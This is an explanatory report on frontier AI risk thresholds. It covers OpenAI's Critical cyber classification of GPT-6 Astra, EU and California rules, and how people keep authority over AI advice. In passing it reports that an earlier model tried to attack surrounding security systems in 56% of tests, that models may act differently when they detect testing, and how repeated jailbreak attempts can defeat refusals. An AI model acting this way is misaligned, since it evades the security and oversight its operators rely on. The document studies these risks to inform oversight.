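An *expected-harm threshold* accounts for exposure and defences and allows comparison with other dangers, such as floods. For example, a regulator might require action if a release adds more than $50 million a year in expected damage. Suppose the best estimate is a 1-in-500 yearly chance of a $10 billion loss. The expected harm is $20 million a year, which is below the threshold. But if the chance could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, the expected harm ranges from $2 million to $200 million. The SaferAI study's range for ransomware was even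 wider.

The rule therefore has to specify which figure in the range to use. Using the top of the range is safer and gives developers a reason to pay for research that narrows it, but it may hold back a harmless model that nobody has studied. A limit for each developer also does not cap their combined harm.

A regulator can also start from the most harm it will tolerate and work backwards to an ability threshold. In the invented fraud example, 150 fraudsters each make 20 attempts a year and take $1.2 million per success. If the regulator will tolerate at most $216 million of harm a year, the threshold is a 6% success rate in realistic tests. The regulator needs to recalculate the threshold whenever the number of fraudsters or attempts changes.

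An *absolute prohibition* forbids something regardless of the estimated risk. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, which treat some risks as intolerable. The case for a ban is strongest when the harm would be irreversible, because nobody could learn from the mistake. UnHerd (2026) reports that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in September to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, also calls for a ban, arguing that it would be a sure way to keep humanity in control.

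The main difficulty with banning AI systems above a certain level of intelligence is that a developer may not know what a training run will produce until it has finished. A ban on nerve gas is easier to enforce because inspectors can look for a stockpile. A ban on a particular act, such as letting an AI system launch a missile, is also easier to enforce. Any national ban leaves other countries free to continue. UnHerd's article gives humanity's survival of plagues, ice ages and nuclear bombs as a reason to doubt that the danger is so great. That is weak reassurance, because none of those could plan around people's defences.

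### OpenAI's decision on Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has classed as Critical in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could no longer rule out that level based on its internal tests. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. It was sensible to act before the tests were complete, because an escaped model could cause harm before its classification was final.

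OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on 1 September. It describes three main pieces of evidence:

- On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have met some of the material in training.
- OpenAI therefore built a version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra succeeded much more often than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
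- In assessments led by experts, Astra attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Its browser attack could run commands on a computer as soon as someone opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control.

These results are good evidence of a dangerous ability, but they don't quite show that Astra meets the definition. OpenAI says that Astra can attack "many" well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, but the announcement describes expert-led tests on one browser and one operating system. If the classification is wrong, it is probably too cautious. The announcement also compares Astra with an older model, not with people, so it doesn't show whether Astra surpasses human experts, or by how much.

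#### What followed

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, paused some training for two weeks, and restarted its large training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face incident as a second reason for this caution, so the threshold alone doesn't explain the delays. The company then limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

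For everyone else, Astra refuses. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including software that looks for misuse and conservative limits for suspicious accounts. A refusal rate should therefore not be treated as the chance of stopping an attacker.

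OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. A result of zero is more reassuring when there are more tests. If an event never happens in *n* independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That is 3% after 100 tests and 0.3% after 1,000. A model might also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

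The restrictions can hinder legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers say the limits leave them worse off than attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. Giving selected defenders access partly addresses this complaint. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO and the cyber agencies of the EU, France, Germany and Poland among the defenders who have used its models. A small software firm may find it harder to get access, so the restrictions make the best use of the adaptation period only if access spreads quickly.

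#### What outsiders could verify

The people who maintain V8 can confirm the two new flaws, and any user can see what the public version refuses. Outsiders can't reproduce the 91.5% without OpenAI's test questions. They also can't check OpenAI's claim that the safeguards it already used in its products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. In August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations on testing. The September announcement contains no results from them, and OpenAI left the details of the safety tests to a later document.

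OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards itself. Its Critical classification is more believable because the company had a commercial reason to avoid a label that delayed its product, although the label also advertises how powerful the model is. Its conclusion that the safeguards are good enough deserves more scrutiny, because it allowed the release to go ahead.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review at each stage of development. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The company has also introduced *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards, which is stronger evidence that its rules can stop a release than the earlier Astra decision was.

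### What the law requires

The main legal duties on developers of the largest models come from the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Both require developers to assess risks, but neither sets a threshold for unacceptable risk.

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning that their abilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code must model how each systemic risk could lead to harm (Measure 3.3) and estimate the probability and severity of that harm, either as numbers or in words such as "moderate" (Measure 3.4). It must also decide in advance what level of risk it will accept.

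The code calls for "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, doesn't define them. One company could submit a simulation with thousands of draws and another a colour-coded risk grid, and a regulator would struggle to compare them. Existing standards offer limited help because most AI standards predate today's general-purpose models and were designed for narrow systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

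SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk and what thresholds they use. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so this penalty constrains developers less when their frameworks commit them to little.

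SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This list doesn't include persuasion, but the EU code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. Evidence that AI can out-persuade expert debaters is therefore relevant to an assessment under the EU code, but one under SB 53 could leave it out.

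California may go further. The Indian Express's *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that in September the governor ordered an expert panel to draft a safety guide and consider emergency shutdown mechanisms.

### Effects that no single developer causes

The phrase "in a single incident" excludes most gradual harms from SB 53. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes effects on society as a whole, but each provider still assesses only its own model. If a hundred thousand researchers use six assistants to write twice as many papers, no single developer has caused the surge in journal submissions, and each can truthfully report that its own model works as intended.

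The table suggests who could assess effects of this kind. The last column matters most, because an assessor without data can only speculate.

| Effect | Possible assessor | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Too many papers or bug reports to check | The institutions that receive them | Shared counts of submissions, errors and waiting times |
| Job applications stop showing effort | Labour ministries and job platforms | Hiring records from before and after AI |
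| Several assistants share a political lean | An election regulator | Permission to test assistants from every large developer |
| Many agents move savings at once | A central bank | Figures on which models customers' agents use |
| A profession loses a skill | Professional bodies | Regular tests without AI |

Some public bodies have started to examine risks across developers. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England has flagged risks from advanced models, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned of an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. The UK AI Security Institute uses experiments and web data to study how people use AI in everyday settings. It concentrates on harms it thinks it can track and reduce. That is a reasonable use of limited money, but slow changes that are hard to track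 may get less attention than they deserve.

Funding also differs greatly between countries. The US counterpart of the British institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI spent $1.2 million on a single search for flaws in the Linux operating system. About eight such searches would use up a $10 million annual budget.

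### Advice that experts can no longer evaluate

A threshold works only if somebody can judge the evidence. Judging it becomes harder when an AI system gives better advice than an expert would and the expert can't tell why it is better. During a storm, for example, an electricity company might receive a plan for rerouting power that looks wrong to its engineers. The engineers would lose most of the system's advantage by rejecting every plan that looks wrong, but their review would catch no errors if they approved every plan.

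The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published *Frontier AI Risks: A Practical Way Forward* in September 2026. As quoted by NDTV, the report says that a critical threshold arrives when keeping meaningful human authority means accepting slower decisions or lower measured performance. By the report's standard, people have meaningful control only if they can reliably judge the evidence, question the options they are given and enforce a different choice.

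An organisation can estimate what it costs to keep human authority over an AI system. Suppose the system's plans succeed 98% of the time, but the best plans that engineers can understand succeed 94% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions a year, using only plans they understand causes 40 extra failures. At $10,000 per failure, that costs $400,000 a year. If understanding the plans would also prevent a disaster costing $100 million, the expense is worthwhile when the yearly chance of that disaster is above 0.4%.

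People who can't evaluate the advice probably can't estimate the 0.4% either. Years of good results aren't enough to establish it, since a system could be excellent on ordinary days and fail in the one storm unlike any before. The organisation should therefore decide in advance which decisions people must be able to understand, starting with those it can't reverse.

Planting known errors, the method described earlier for detecting lost skills, can also show whether experts can still judge the advice. If they spot flawed recommendations no better than chance, their approval isn't a safeguard. The test works only where someone knows the right answer. Elsewhere, experts may be able to check the result without following the reasoning, as when engineers test a new bridge design on a scale model. A small trial also works if any harm would appear quickly.

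Slower decisions are sometimes more dangerous. An intruder can copy a hospital's records within minutes, so waiting for a committee to approve a response could leave the hospital unable to stop the theft. People can keep authority in such cases by setting limits beforehand, for instance by letting software disconnect office computers but never the machines that keep patients alive. They can review what the software did afterwards.

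Enforcing an alternative is the hardest of the three requirements. The Turing report calls an AI "kill switch" a metaphor, not a proven engineering solution, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by an executive at a data company, explains that a large organisation may run thousands of models and agents, so switching everything off would also stop services that are working properly. He recommends being able to withdraw one agent's access without affecting the others. The organisation also needs another way to do the work, or managers will hesitate to withdraw an agent's access. The Turing report accordingly calls for verification to cover the people, organisations and processes around a model as well as the model itself.

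### A checklist for a finished analysis

The table lists eight things to look for in a risk analysis, with the usual sign that each is missing. The last column applies the list to *Path to Astra*. Because *Path to Astra* is a short announcement rather than a full assessment, its gaps are mainly things to check for in the longer documents that accompany a release.

| Look for | Sign that it is missing | *Path to Astra* |
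|---|---|---|
| A stated comparator | The words "expert-level" or "superhuman", with no people named | Partly: it names an older model, but no human group |
| A baseline | A figure for harm with AI and nothing to subtract from it | Partly: it gives the older model's ability, but not the number of attacks expected without Astra |
| A map of mediation | Only a user and a model appear, with no products or agents between them and other people | Partly: it says what happens in ChatGPT, Codex and other software when a monitor stops a task, but not whom this affects |
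| Missing links named | A test score in one sentence and a disaster in the next | Partly: it separates misuse from a model acting alone, but not the other things an attacker would need |
| Defenders included | Victims who never react | Yes, though it doesn't estimate how fast they could fix flaws |
| Uncertainty shown | Exact percentages without ranges | No: the text gives 91.5% and 56% as single figures |
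| Disagreement recorded | "Experts concluded", with no dissent | No: it reports one conclusion |
| Events that would force a revision | A publication date, but no reason ever to reopen the analysis | Partly: it promises to investigate new ways round the safeguards, but names no result that would withdraw the model |

How much each item matters depends on the decision. An attack can harm a hospital whether or not the attacker is better than a human expert, so the lack of a human comparator does little to weaken the Critical classification. The same omission would be a serious fault in a report claiming that AI will replace security staff. For the classification, the missing baseline matters more, because without it nobody can say how much risk Astra adds.

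The last item is the easiest to fix. OpenAI could have said that it would reopen the decision if outside testers got the public version to produce a working attack on a hardened system, or if investigators linked Astra to a serious break-in. Such a commitment has no drawback on the day of release and makes it harder to explain away bad news later.

A developer could also write a paragraph under each of the eight headings and still have a poor analysis. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the report's warning that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and an analysis that relies on them alone has this weakness even if it covers every heading. For each item, the reader should ask whether a different answer would have changed the decision. If the developer would have released the model regardless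 of the baseline, the range or the expert dissent, the analysis didn't inform the decision.
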